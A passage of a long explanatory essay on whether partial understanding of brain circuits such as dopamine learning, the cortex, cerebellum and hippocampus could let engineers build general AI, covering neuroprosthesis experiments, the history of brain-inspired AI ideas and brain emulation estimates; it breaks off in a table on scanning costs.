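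Dopamine probably also signals more than one kind of error. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine in rats tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value. According to *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, dopamine in the tail of the striatum signals how unexpected an animal's own movement was. This signal can't teach a mouse to seek rewards, but it helps turn an action the mouse often repeats into a habit. Dopamine also rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the simplest version of the theory predicts no error there. *A new dual-process theory solves the mystery of dopamine ramps* (Petrova, 2026) describes a model that explains the rise by combining two types of learning.

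An AI designer could work despite most of this uncertainty, because temporal-difference learning, ANCCR and the extra error signals are all defined precisely enough to program. The larger gaps are outside the formula. The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain decides what a reward is worth, or how different areas use the error. The 1997 model kept track of time by giving every moment after the light its own adjustable number, but Schultz and colleagues admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain keeps track of time. Most importantly, a forecast has to start from a description of the situation. In the worked example, the description was just whether a light was on or off. A person deciding whether to change jobs needs a much richer description, and most of it has to come from the cortex.

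### Does the whole cortex run one algorithm?

Different areas of the cortex handle sight, hearing, movement, language and planning, but the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle suggested in 1978 that they all process their different signals in the same way. This idea is called *cortical uniformity*. It matters a lot to the argument about AI because, if it is right, researchers have one algorithm to find instead of dozens.

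In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes argues that anybody who really understood one area of the cortex would be well on the way to understanding the others. He doesn't claim that every patch of cortex is identical, which hardly anyone believes. The areas could still learn at different speeds, receive different error signals and connect to each other in complicated ways, as the parts of an artificial network can.

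Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which Mriganka Sur's laboratory rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the pathway that normally carries sound. The ferrets' auditory cortex developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could use these cells to see. In people who have been blind from an early age, the visual cortex takes part in reading Braille. Infants also sometimes recover fully from brain damage, presumably because other areas take over the work of the damaged ones.

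Byrnes adds an argument from anatomy. Most of the human cortex has six layers of cells, but some older areas have three, and one type shades gradually into the other. Evolution could produce such a gradient by adjusting the settings of a single algorithm. It is much harder to see how evolution could turn one algorithm into a completely different one through small steps that all worked. Engineers also now train AI networks of the same basic design to produce text, images, music and movements for robots, which removes an objection that once looked strong, that a single method couldn't learn such different skills.

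This shows that one method could be enough, but the cortex may still use several. Areas of the cortex differ in the thickness of their layers and the shapes of their neurons, and one well-known map divides the human cortex into 180 areas. The map of line angles in the ferrets' rewired cortex was also less orderly than a normal one, which suggests that the auditory cortex was at least partly specialised for sound. In *A lightly-edited email conversation*, Marblestone takes a position in between. He hoped that researchers could break the brain's work down into a list of computations of reasonable size, and thought it might be better still to ask how many kinds of learning rule there are. A programmer could work with a list of ten rules almost as well as with one.

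### What the algorithm might be

Even if the cortex runs a single algorithm, somebody has to find it. The best-known candidate is *predictive coding*. On this theory, each level of the cortex tries to predict the activity of the level below it, and the lower level sends back only the part that the prediction got wrong. In the simplest version, if x is the activity of the lower level, s is the higher level's summary of what is going on, and W is the set of connection strengths that turn the summary into a prediction, then

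e = x − Ws

where e is the error. Within a fraction of a second, the higher level adjusts s to make e smaller, and this is perception. Over a longer time, each connection in W changes in proportion to the error at one end of it multiplied by the activity at the other, and this is learning. Neurons could plausibly do that, because each synapse uses only information from the two cells it joins.

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built such a model in 1999 and trained it on photographs of natural scenes. Some of its units responded strongly to a short line but weakly to a longer one, because the rest of a long line is easy to predict from its surroundings. Many cells in the visual cortex behave the same way. Cells in several areas also respond more to surprising sights and sounds than to expected ones. However, cells respond less to almost anything that repeats, so it is hard to tell whether a weaker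 response comes from successful prediction or from fatigue. The theory also requires separate groups of neurons to carry predictions and errors, and nobody has shown that the whole cortex has them.

Other theorists start from backpropagation because it works so well in AI. Neurons almost certainly can't run it in its standard form. The errors would have to travel backwards through connections exactly as strong as the forward ones, but a synapse carries signals mainly in one direction and can't detect the strength of another. Many groups have therefore proposed mechanisms that neurons could use to get similar results. Predictive coding may be one, because James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that a predictive coding network can come close to the changes that backpropagation would make.

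A third theory, from Jeff Hawkins, founder of the research company Numenta, is that each of the cortex's many thousands of small columns learns its own model of whole objects, and that the columns combine their results by something like a vote.

All three ideas are definite enough for people to have written programs based on them, but none of the programs has learned anything like what a human cortex learns. Predictive coding explains a good deal about perception but much less about how people plan a week or follow an argument. The theories are also hard to test against each other, because they differ mainly in how synapses change, which is what researchers find hardest to measure in a living brain. The field isn't organised around settling such questions either, and in a 2025 survey of neuroscience by The Transmitter, many researchers said it was becoming more fragmented. The cortex is still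 hard to understand, as Legg described it in 2009, though theorists now have far better artificial networks to compare it with.

### The cerebellum and the hippocampus

Around 1970 David Marr and James Albus independently proposed a theory of the cerebellum that most later theories build on. Nearly all the neurons in the cerebellum are tiny granule cells, which combine incoming signals in an enormous number of ways and pass the results to much larger neurons called Purkinje cells. Each Purkinje cell also receives a single *climbing fibre*, which fires when something has gone wrong. This weakens the synapses that were active just before.

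Suppose an animal hears a tone and then feels a puff of air in its eye. The puff makes the climbing fibre fire. After many repetitions, the tone excites the Purkinje cell less, and the cell pauses. Purkinje cells normally hold back the neurons that drive movement, so the pause lets the eye close just before the puff arrives.

The way granule cells mix their inputs is an example of *pattern separation*, which Byrnes describes as a less demanding substitute for an extra layer of learning. If a circuit combines its inputs at random in enough ways, some combinations will happen to be useful, and a single layer of adjustable synapses can pick those out. The Kenyon cells in a fly's mushroom body seem to work the same way.

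This algorithm is easy to program, and experiments on blinking and eye movements support it well. But climbing fibres sometimes fire for rewards and other events that aren't obviously errors. The cerebellum also plays some part in language, thought and emotion, and researchers don't agree on whether it does the same calculation for all of them. These uncertainties may not matter much for AI, since a few people born without a cerebellum have lived independently and held jobs.

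The hippocampus contains *place cells*, which each fire when an animal is in a particular spot and together form a map of its surroundings. When a rat rests or sleeps after running through a maze, its place cells often fire again in the same order, but many times faster. Neuroscientists call this *replay* and have proposed several functions for it, including strengthening memories, training the cortex and helping the animal plan its next route.

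AI developers already use something similar. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the program with which DeepMind learned to play Atari games in 2013 partly used a digital version of hippocampal replay. It stored recent experiences and repeatedly revisited them in random order. This is the best example of useful borrowing from the hippocampus, but it is weaker than it looks, because Long-Ji Lin had introduced the technique to machine learning in the early 1990s, before neuroscientists published their first clear recordings of replay. Knowing that the brain did something similar probably encouraged DeepMind's engineers more than it showed them what to build. Nobody has a complete algorithm for how the hippocampus chooses what to store or how it links one memory to another.

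### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes's case that researchers could understand the cortex fairly soon depends on dividing the brain into two subsystems. He assigns the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, hippocampus and part of the amygdala to the *learning subsystem*. The cortex and striatum make up about 80 percent of the human brain by volume, and the cerebellum about 10 percent. The *steering subsystem*, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, makes up less than 10 percent.

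Byrnes thinks that the learning subsystem *learns from scratch*, meaning that its output is at first no more useful to the animal than random noise and becomes useful only through learning. Its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and the settings of each area are innate, so it isn't a blank slate. But it has to learn its contents, just as a new memory stick has a complicated design but no files.

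The steering subsystem, by contrast, contains a large collection of special-purpose circuits that evolution built one at a time. Byrnes's *Two subsystems* compares them to the part of a tax program that lists which form to attach in which state. One circuit produces goosebumps in the cold. Another makes a mouse run when it detects a dark shape growing larger overhead, which is usually a bird. These circuits can change with experience, but only in limited ways. One in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive if it keeps winning fights, and that circuit may need to store little more than a running count.

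The steering subsystem also supplies the reward, r, in the formula for dopamine. On this view, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status mainly because their brainstems and hypothalamuses reward different things, even though their cortexes learn in much the same way.

The division explains why mammals seem to have two visual systems, one in the cortex and another in the superior colliculus, at the top of the brainstem. Byrnes argues that both are necessary, though some writers regard the arrangement as clumsy design. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, no gene can specify in advance which of its neurons will come to represent an approaching bird, so genes can't connect those neurons to the circuit for running away. An innate tendency to run from birds therefore requires a detector outside the visual cortex that is also innate.

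Researchers might understand the cortex before the hypothalamus, even though the cortex is far larger and does far more impressive things. Most of the cortex's complexity is learned, so a researcher who wants to build another one only has to explain how it learns, not what it has learned. Engineers can likewise train language models without being able to explain what the models have learned.

Byrnes also thinks the procedure has to be fairly simple because it is so general. Human brains invented quantum mechanics, which our ancestors never needed. An algorithm that relies on broad regularities, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things, could do this, but it is hard to imagine how a set of special tricks for life on the savannah could. Researchers who wanted to understand all of the steering subsystem, by contrast, would have to work through it circuit by circuit.

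Some evidence from cell biology fits this picture. In a 2023 study cited by Asterisk, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. A structure made of many special-purpose circuits would need many cell types, while one that mostly repeats a learning algorithm could work with fewer.

Still, a short algorithm isn't necessarily easy to find. Researchers can already explain some individual steering circuits better than any patch of cortex. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company, and David Anderson's at Caltech has found others that control mating. Understanding one such circuit is a small job, but researchers who half understand the cortex may still be missing the idea that makes it work. So the division is a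 good reason to expect researchers to understand the cortex before they understand *all* of the hypothalamus and brainstem, but we can't use it to predict when. Byrnes also leaves the timing open, and won't rule out that people will work out the learning algorithms within five years or that they will need a hundred.

The order would matter for AI because engineers might not need most of the steering subsystem. They could write their own rewards, perhaps including artificial curiosity, and leave out hunger, fear of spiders and, more worryingly, compassion.

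### Does the cortex really start with nothing?

Byrnes says he doesn't know how many neuroscientists agree with him, because few have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He expects support from researchers such as Randall O'Reilly, who model the brain as networks of simple units. Asterisk's account is favorable to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details".

Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold nearly the opposite view, that evolution has equipped the mind with many specialised modules. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the related argument that animals have little time to learn most of what they do, so their genes must build brains whose wiring is already useful at birth. He concluded that AI researchers should pay more attention to that wiring and less to clever learning rules.

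Byrnes replies that people who argue this way treat the brain as a single thing. A newborn animal's abilities show that some part of its brain is innate, but that part could be the brainstem. He cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who conclude that the human cortex has no control over movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains it gradually over the first year and beyond. This is good evidence about movement, but weaker evidence about perception or language. Evidence from infants is also hard to interpret. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out a tongue, because they also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. By three months, a baby has been awake for about four million seconds and could have learned a great deal.

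It is also hard to say when the cortex starts learning. Neurons are still moving into place and forming synapses when the first signals arrive, and waves of activity from the retina shape a young animal's visual system before it opens its eyes. Genes and learning therefore build the cortex together. Byrnes could accept this, because his claim is about what a program that did the cortex's job would look like, and that program could start with a learning algorithm and some artificial practice data. But the more the outcome depends on that early shaping, the more an engineer would have to copy besides the learning rule.

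Byrnes rejects the *triune brain*, a popular idea from the 1960s and 1970s in which evolution stacked a mammal's brain on top of a lizard's, though others may object that his theory sounds like it. Neuroscientists have rejected it too, partly because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of all its supposed layers. In Byrnes's theory, both subsystems are ancient, and evolution changed their sizes. The cortex, striatum and some neighbouring structures fill 22 percent of a frog's brain, 51 percent of a chicken's, 79 percent of a chimpanzee's and 87 percent of a person's. These figures suggest that flexible behaviour requires a lot of learning tissue, though they don't show that the tissue starts out empty.

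Language may be the most important test of how much the cortex learns and how much is innate. Large language models show that a system can master grammar without having any built in, but they are trained on vastly more words than a child ever hears. If children need fewer words because the cortex has a better learning algorithm, discovering that algorithm would be very valuable for AI. But if they need fewer because evolution has wired some knowledge of language into the cortex, the algorithm would be less useful by itself, and engineers would also have to find out what the wiring contains.

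## Could engineers build general AI from brain parts they only partly understand?

Programmers can already write code that approximates fairly well how the brain learns from reward, but nobody can do the same for how the cortex learns. According to premise 2, partial understanding like this will be enough for general AI once engineers fill the gaps with components of their own. Whether that is right depends on how well engineers must understand a part to copy what it does, and on how many parts an AI can do without.

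### Complicated mechanisms with simple jobs

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes distinguishes how a circuit physically works (its mechanism) from what it does for the animal (its function). He suspects that some of the brain's mechanisms are too strange for anyone to explain in practice, but thinks a programmer can still reproduce their useful functions.

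One of his examples is a circuit that Adrian Thompson of Sussex University designed in 1996, using artificial evolution, to tell a tone of 1 kilohertz from one of 10 kilohertz. A program tested each generation of designs on a real chip and let the better ones reproduce. After thousands of generations, according to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), one design could tell the tones apart without a clock or any outside components. It needed only 37 logic gates. Some had no path to the output, but the circuit worked worse without them. The design also behaved differently on other chips of the same model, because it relied on electrical quirks that a human designer would have avoided. Thompson studied the circuit in detail in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997).

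An engineer who only wants to tell the tones apart can ignore all of it. In a hundredth of a second, the low tone goes through 10 cycles and the high tone through 100, so a program can distinguish them just by counting cycles.

Byrnes also mentioned the five-state "busy beaver" problem, a puzzle about how long very short programs can run before they stop. The programs are simple, but at the time nobody knew whether some of them would ever stop. An online collaboration solved the problem in 2024, so something that looks inscrutable may just need more work. This does little to weaken Byrnes's argument, which requires only that explaining a mechanism takes much longer than programming its function.

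Motion detection is a better example, because it comes from real nervous systems. In passages Byrnes quotes, *The Idea of the Brain* describes a dispute of more than fifty years between two models, one based on a weevil and one on a rabbit. In the weevil model, a cell multiplies the signal from one point by a slightly delayed signal from the point next to it, so it responds mainly to things moving in one direction. In the rabbit model, a delayed signal from the neighbouring point cancels the response to things moving the wrong way. A 2017 wiring map of a fly's motion circuit didn't settle the dispute, but a programmer can use either model, since both detect motion.

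### What one line of code leaves out

Byrnes's best-known example is the lobster's stomach circuit, whose rhythm he can write in one line of Python. Eve Marder has spent forty years studying the circuit's thirty or so neurons, according to Tuthill (2018) in *Profound rumblings from the bowels of the lobster*. She told the *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2018) that many of the properties that matter to the circuit vary two- to sixfold. Each animal seems to have found its own way of producing a good enough rhythm. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* simulates two circuits with completely different ion channels and synapses whose neurons fire in the same pattern. This supports Byrnes in one respect, because if the mechanism differs from one animal to the next, the function they share is a sensible thing to copy.

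According to *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*, however, the circuit produces two rhythms rather than a single beat. The fast one has a period of about a second, the slow one takes 5 to 15 seconds, and they move different regions of the stomach. In *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated*, Powell, Haddad and colleagues (2021) found that in crabs at about 11°C, each slow cycle contains a whole number of fast ones. When the team warmed the circuit from 7°C to 23°C, the two rhythms sped up by similar amounts.

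A programmer who knew this could add a second line of code, and wouldn't need to worry about temperature because a computer's clock doesn't speed up in warm water. But biologists learned it by experimenting on the animal, and a programmer who had settled for one sine wave would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. Byrnes can answer that, for the cortex, people have a list of human abilities to check a program against. If the program has them all, whatever the programmer left out didn't matter, but if it lacks some, the programmer knows that something is missing and still has to find out what.

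This list of abilities is also why Byrnes expects human intelligence to be easier to reproduce than the nervous system of a 100-neuron worm. A commenter objected that "key operating principles" means algorithms for the human but every molecular cause for the worm. Byrnes had added a similar clarification, saying he considers it feasible to explain how a nervous system produces one identifiable set of behaviours, but not every way it helps the animal survive and breed. That claim is reasonable, but it compares two goals more than two species. An engineer who wanted only one of the worm's abilities, such as crawling towards food, would have a far easier task than one who wanted human intelligence.

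### Neuroscience methods on a chip from a games console

Byrnes assumes that researchers can find out what a brain part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the usual methods for doing so on a device that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. This processor ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Other engineers had already photographed the silicon under a microscope, traced its 3,510 transistors and built a simulation that could run old video games.

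Jonas and Kording treated a microprocessor's transistors as neurons and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours. They had a perfect wiring map and a recording of every transistor, the kind of data neuroscientists want for the brain.

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors were necessary for only one of the games | No transistor specialises in a game; they make up simple components such as adders |
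| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | A few followed the brightness closely | The examples they examined have no direct role in setting it |
| Average the activity of a region | Rhythms resembling those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predict one region's activity from another's | Several real influences between regions | The method also missed real influences and found a false one |
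| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its read–write signal | These signals say little about how the chip processes information |

An engineering student would explain that the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, stores the result and moves on to the next instruction. None of the methods led to that explanation. Disabling transistors showed that 1,560 of them were necessary for all three games and 1,565 for none, but this result, though accurate, is almost useless for understanding how the processor works.

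The experiment was a harsh test in some ways. Jonas and Kording simulated only ten seconds of each game, and judged the effect of disabling a transistor by whether the game still drew its first picture. They also say that better theories would have helped, because somebody who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. Byrnes thinks progress happens this way, through researchers who already know what useful algorithms look like and then search the brain for them. So the study is strong evidence against waiting for an explanation to emerge from large amounts of data, but weaker evidence against testing a good guess.

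Kording later took a view closer to Byrnes's. In a paper with Timothy Lillicrap, he argued that people can describe a trained network's architecture, its learning rule and what it learned from, even if nobody can summarise what the network does. Adam Marblestone, who runs the non-profit Convergent Research and used to work in DeepMind's neuroscience team, described this argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Marblestone wants neuroscientists to describe the brain in the same terms. A complete wiring map wouldn't reveal the learning rule by itself, but it would rule out many candidates.

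The study is more encouraging for emulation. The simulated chip ran the games because its makers knew the wiring and how a transistor responds to its inputs, without needing the methods that failed. Hanson expects brain emulation to work the same way. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron.

It also shows how easy it is to copy the wrong function. Someone who watched only the screen could write a good version of Donkey Kong, but that would reproduce only one game, whereas the processor's function is to run any program. Likewise, a program that did what an adult's visual cortex does would not be able to learn to see.

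### Abilities that depend on several parts

Engineers might know what each part does and still fail, because some abilities depend on how the parts work together. In *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits*, Städele and Stein (2022) heated only the ganglion that contains the crab's stomach circuit, and the circuit's slow rhythm collapsed. When they also heated the ganglia upstream, the rhythm returned, and a neuron that carries neuropeptides to the circuit became more active. Someone who studied the circuit by itself would have concluded that it can't work at the higher temperature.

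Marblestone gave a human example, based on a theory of Byrnes's. Hearing "there's a spider on your back" can frighten someone, even though evolution could not have wired the brain to recognise an English word. On this theory, the brainstem has a crude detector for small dark things that skitter towards the body, and it makes a person flinch. A group of neurons in the amygdala learns to predict the flinch from what the cortex is doing just beforehand. The cortex has learned a concept of spiders, which becomes active at the sight of one but also at the word. So the predictor responds to the word too, and the person feels afraid.

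None of these parts could do this without the others. An engineer who copied the cortex and the brainstem but left out the predictor would get an AI that feared spiders but didn't react to warnings about them. Marblestone calls the theory very speculative and admits that it is hard to name the next experiment that would test it. But the theory is definite enough to program, so engineers may still be able to build an ability that depends on several parts, though they would have one more thing to find out.

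Michael Arbib, who has modelled brains for decades, thinks researchers neglect this kind of question. In *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* (2025), he urges them to study brains as systems made of systems, and warns that success in fitting artificial networks to brain recordings could distract them from finding out how brains work.

### How many parts can be missing?

Suppose that general AI needs four brain functions and a way of making them work together. For each of the five, let *u* be the chance that researchers understand it well enough to program it, and *s* the chance that an engineered substitute works if they don't. The chance that engineers have something usable is then

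u + (1 − u) × s

The numbers below are made up, and only show how the calculation works.

| What the AI needs | Understood (u) | Substitute works if not (s) | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from reward | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| The cortex's way of learning | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Memory for single events | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.82 |
| Suitable drives and rewards | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| A way of combining them | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

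If the five are independent, the chance that researchers understand all of them is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 1 percent. If engineers can use substitutes for those that aren't understood, the chance of having a working version of all five is about 25 percent. Fully understanding reward would add almost nothing. But if a substitute for the cortex had a 90 percent chance of working instead of 50, the overall chance would rise to about 35 percent.

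The five are probably not independent, since a discovery about the cortex would also help explain how it uses memory. That raises the chance that all five hold, but never above the figure for the weakest item, here 65 percent. In this example, most of the chance of success comes from the substitutes, and each substitute moves the project closer to the direct route. Someone who defends premise 2 by citing progress in artificial networks is relying less and less on the brain.

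The calculation also depends on what goes into the table, and brains can do without a surprising amount. People can live without a cerebellum, and some have grown up with only one hemisphere of the cortex. Byrnes thinks many of the differences between humans and rats lie in complicated social instincts, which he expects to be hard to understand but doesn't consider necessary for general AI. Marblestone adds that children may need to make eye contact before they can learn to talk, but that language models learned language without it. A shorter table makes premise 2 much easier to believe, but nobody can be sure what belongs in it until someone builds an AI that works.

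### Replacing part of a living brain

Medical researchers have tested a more direct version of the question by connecting artificial parts to real brains. The clearest success is a replacement for a small part of the cerebellum, for which Marr and Albus had proposed a theory around 1970. Hogri, Bamford and colleagues connected a chip to the brains of three anaesthetised rats (*A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis*, 2015). Rats normally learn to blink at a sound that comes before a puff of air to the eye, but they don't learn this under anaesthesia, so any learning had to come from the chip.

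The chip contained one artificial synapse. Electrodes in the brainstem picked up the rat's responses to the sound and the puff. Each time the chip detected the sound, it started a signal that gradually faded. When the signal fell below a threshold, the chip made the rat blink by stimulating the cells that control its face. If a puff came while the sound was on, the chip weakened the synapse, so that the next signal started lower and crossed the threshold earlier. If the sound came alone, the chip strengthened the synapse again.

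The rats first blinked at the sound after 53, 56 and 17 trials. By the end of training, they did so on 45, 23 and 50 percent of trials. The puff came 300 milliseconds after the sound began. Two rats blinked at about that time, after 313 and 342 milliseconds on average, but the third blinked too early, after 169, because the chip kept detecting puffs that hadn't happened. When the puffs stopped, the first two rats soon stopped blinking at the sound, while the third unlearned the response only partly. Herreros, Giovannucci and colleagues (2014), in *A Cerebellar Neuroprosthetic System*, had already shown that a rat with such a device could learn, keep and lose the reflex while anaesthesia kept the rat's own circuit inactive.

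A real cerebellum may use hundreds of thousands of synapses or more to learn this, but one was enough for a recognisable version. This is what Byrnes would predict. But the task was very simple, the researchers knew it in advance, and the chip controlled only when the eyelid blinked, not how it moved. Hogri and colleagues don't treat the result as proof that their model matches the real mechanism.

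The best-known attempt to replace a more complicated part is the hippocampal prosthesis begun by Ted Berger, whose method Koene cited in 2014. The prosthesis uses the firing of neurons in one area of the hippocampus, CA3, to predict what the next area, CA1, should do, and then stimulates CA1 to match. Berger's group tested it on rats after chemically damaging the connection between the two areas. According to *Memory Prosthesis*, the rats succeeded at a memory task more than 90 percent of the time with the chip and less than 50 percent without it.

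In people, the results are less clear. Memory scores improved by about 35 percent in the first trial, which had eight patients, but *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a 2026 review, cautions that nobody has yet established how general the effect is. The device in that trial did not take into account what the patients were trying to remember. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tried to strengthen memories of particular kinds of things.

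The fourteen patients already had electrodes in the hippocampus because doctors were looking for the source of their epilepsy. The team recorded each patient's neurons during a task with pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. They then used a model to calculate a firing pattern for each category, leaving out whatever the categories had in common. In a later session, the electrodes delivered one of these patterns for four seconds as a new picture appeared. About 15 to 75 minutes later, the patients rated how familiar various pictures looked.

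Memory improved in 9 of the 67 testable combinations of patient and category, and got worse in 5. With all categories combined, three patients improved and four got worse. The wrong category's pattern improved memory in 7 combinations and worsened it in 9, so the patterns were less specific than the team had hoped. The most promising results came from six patients with impaired memory and electrodes on both sides of the brain, five of whom improved in at least one category. All these results are uncertain because each comparison used only six or seven trials with the matching pattern. Roeder and colleagues put the statistical power at about 10 percent, so they would miss a real effect about nine times out of ten.

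None of these patients had lost a hippocampus, so the device assisted a working part instead of replacing one. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* argues that a true prosthesis would have to replace the hippocampus's output. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, another recent review, describes the field as still largely exploratory because the mechanisms of human memory remain unclear.

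Hogri and colleagues contrast the cerebellar chip with the hippocampal models they knew of. Those models captured what a healthy brain had already learned but could not learn anything new, so a patient who relied on one would be like someone who can't form new memories. The chip could learn but started with nothing learned, like a patient who has lost all earlier memories. An AI designer needs parts that can learn, and so far researchers have managed this only for a learned eyeblink.

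### Which way have ideas travelled?

If partial knowledge of the brain is enough to build AI, it should have helped AI developers already. Demis Hassabis and three colleagues argued in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that it had, both by giving engineers ideas for new algorithms and by giving them more reason to pursue algorithms they already had. *The Neuroscience of Spatial Navigation and the Relationship to Artificial Intelligence* cites their paper for the claim that many leading AI algorithms began with ideas from psychology and neuroscience. The history of four of those ideas is more mixed.

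*Convolutional networks*, which recognise images, are the best example of an idea that AI took from the brain. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to a line at a particular angle in a particular place, and others that respond to the same line anywhere in a small area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima copied this layout in an artificial network with alternating layers of the two kinds of unit. In the late 1980s Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation, a method that came from engineers rather than from recordings of neurons. Convolutional networks have since become useful to neuroscience too. Marblestone told Patel that they now predict activity in the brain's visual system better than other models do, even when trained on pictures of cats.

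Temporal-difference learning began with data on how animals behave, became an algorithm, and only then became a theory of dopamine. The evidence from the brain gave researchers more confidence in an algorithm they already had. Marblestone thinks this evidence is part of the reason DeepMind used the method at all. Replay has a similar history, since machine learning researchers had it before neuroscientists had clear recordings of it in rats.

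The fourth idea, *attention*, is central to today's language models. Psychologists had long used the word for concentrating on one thing among many, and Hassabis and colleagues listed it among the ideas AI took from the brain, citing networks that examine a picture in a series of glimpses, as eyes do. But the version in language models came from work on translation in 2014. Earlier translation programs turned a whole sentence into one list of numbers of fixed length, and did badly on long sentences. With attention, the program gives every word of the original a score for its relevance to the word it is about to write, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. This calculation did not come from brain recordings, but neuroscientists are now considering whether brains do something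 like it. *From generative AI to the brain* (Gros, 2025) includes attention among five topics on which neuroscience could learn from machine learning.

Patel put to Marblestone the sceptical view that neuroscience made one big contribution to AI, the artificial neuron, and that since then people have mostly invented things for AI and afterwards noticed them in the brain. Marblestone largely agreed that the best theories in computational neuroscience came about this way. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* describes the influence between the fields as more even, and counts the hippocampus as an inspiration for networks with a separate memory store. But even the artificial neuron came only partly from neuroscience, because Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who proposed it, also drew on Alan Turing's theory of computation.

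In *Inspired, but not mimicking*, the AI researcher Zhi-Hua Zhou says that translating findings about the brain directly into algorithms is very difficult and often gains little. Neuroscience is more useful for suggesting what to try, and engineers then have to work out how. All four cases fit this pattern, which weakens the argument from partial understanding. Hints from the brain have saved AI researchers some searching, but nobody has yet copied a complete algorithm from a brain into a machine.

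One could reply that the record reflects how little neuroscientists used to know. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki goes further, as Marblestone explained to Patel, and thinks they have been looking for the wrong things. He thinks concepts from psychology and AI are inventions that may not match anything in the brain, and that researchers should start from the brain and develop a new vocabulary. If he is right, the most useful ideas could be ones that AI researchers would never think of. It would also mean that much of what looks like partial understanding of the brain today is just ideas that neuroscientists took from AI.

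### Does the brain still have something AI lacks?

Artificial neural networks have moved far from the brains they were modeled on. Matthew Cobb, who wrote *The Idea of the Brain*, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". But these differences are useful to engineers only where the brain's way is better.

Marblestone's main candidate, in December 2025, was the *loss function*, the formula that scores a network's errors during training. AI developers like simple ones, such as one that scores how well a model predicts the next word. Evolution may have given the brain many loss functions, each for a particular area and stage of development, which together act as a curriculum. This might help explain why people learn so much from so little. A rule that rewards a baby for looking at faces takes up little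 space in the genome but could lead to a lot of learning.

The other candidate is a more flexible kind of prediction. A language model predicts what comes next, whereas an area of cortex might be able to predict any part of its input from any other, such as a sight from a sound or the middle of a sentence from its two ends. Patel asked why developers couldn't get the same result by training a network to fill in all sorts of gaps. Marblestone said that might be the way to do it. If so, engineers could get the benefit without finding out how the cortex does it. Marblestone also found it "kind of crazy" that developers had got so far with reinforcement learning that left out value functions, the forecasts of future reward at the centre of temporal-difference learning. But AI researchers have had that idea since the 1980s and can return to it whenever it is useful.

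Marblestone doesn't strongly claim that language models can't reach general AI without such ideas, and the models have since solved famous problems in mathematics. *Brain-AI convergence*, published in June 2026, finds that these models already share several features with the neocortex, including learning from prediction errors and a form of attention arranged in levels, and argues that copying the brain more closely in these respects could make AI more efficient. That may be true, but greater efficiency would matter less than finding something general AI needs and current models lack. The more features the models already share with the brain, the fewer remain for engineers to copy.

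If Marblestone is right about loss functions, the most valuable ideas left to discover are in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes expects researchers to have to work through special-purpose circuits one by one. Understanding the cortex would then not be enough to match the way people learn. Premise 2 could still be true, because an AI may need only a few of those circuits. Marblestone suggests the ones for curiosity and perhaps for some interest in other people, and thinks a system that starts as a trained language model might need even less.

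## When could a human brain emulation be ready?

In an essay for Asimov Press, Schons guesses that the first emulation of a human brain could run by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. He calls this estimate optimistic and says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer, so the late end of his range is close to 2100.

To emulate a human brain, researchers would have to scan one, trace the wiring in the images, learn the rules the neurons follow, and run the resulting model. The figures below come from Schons's essay and from Zanichelli and colleagues.

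| Job | What researchers can do now | Cost | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Image about 1 cubic millimetre of cortex finely enough to see synapses | $200–300 million for a mouse brain (2023 estimate) | Number and speed of microscopes |
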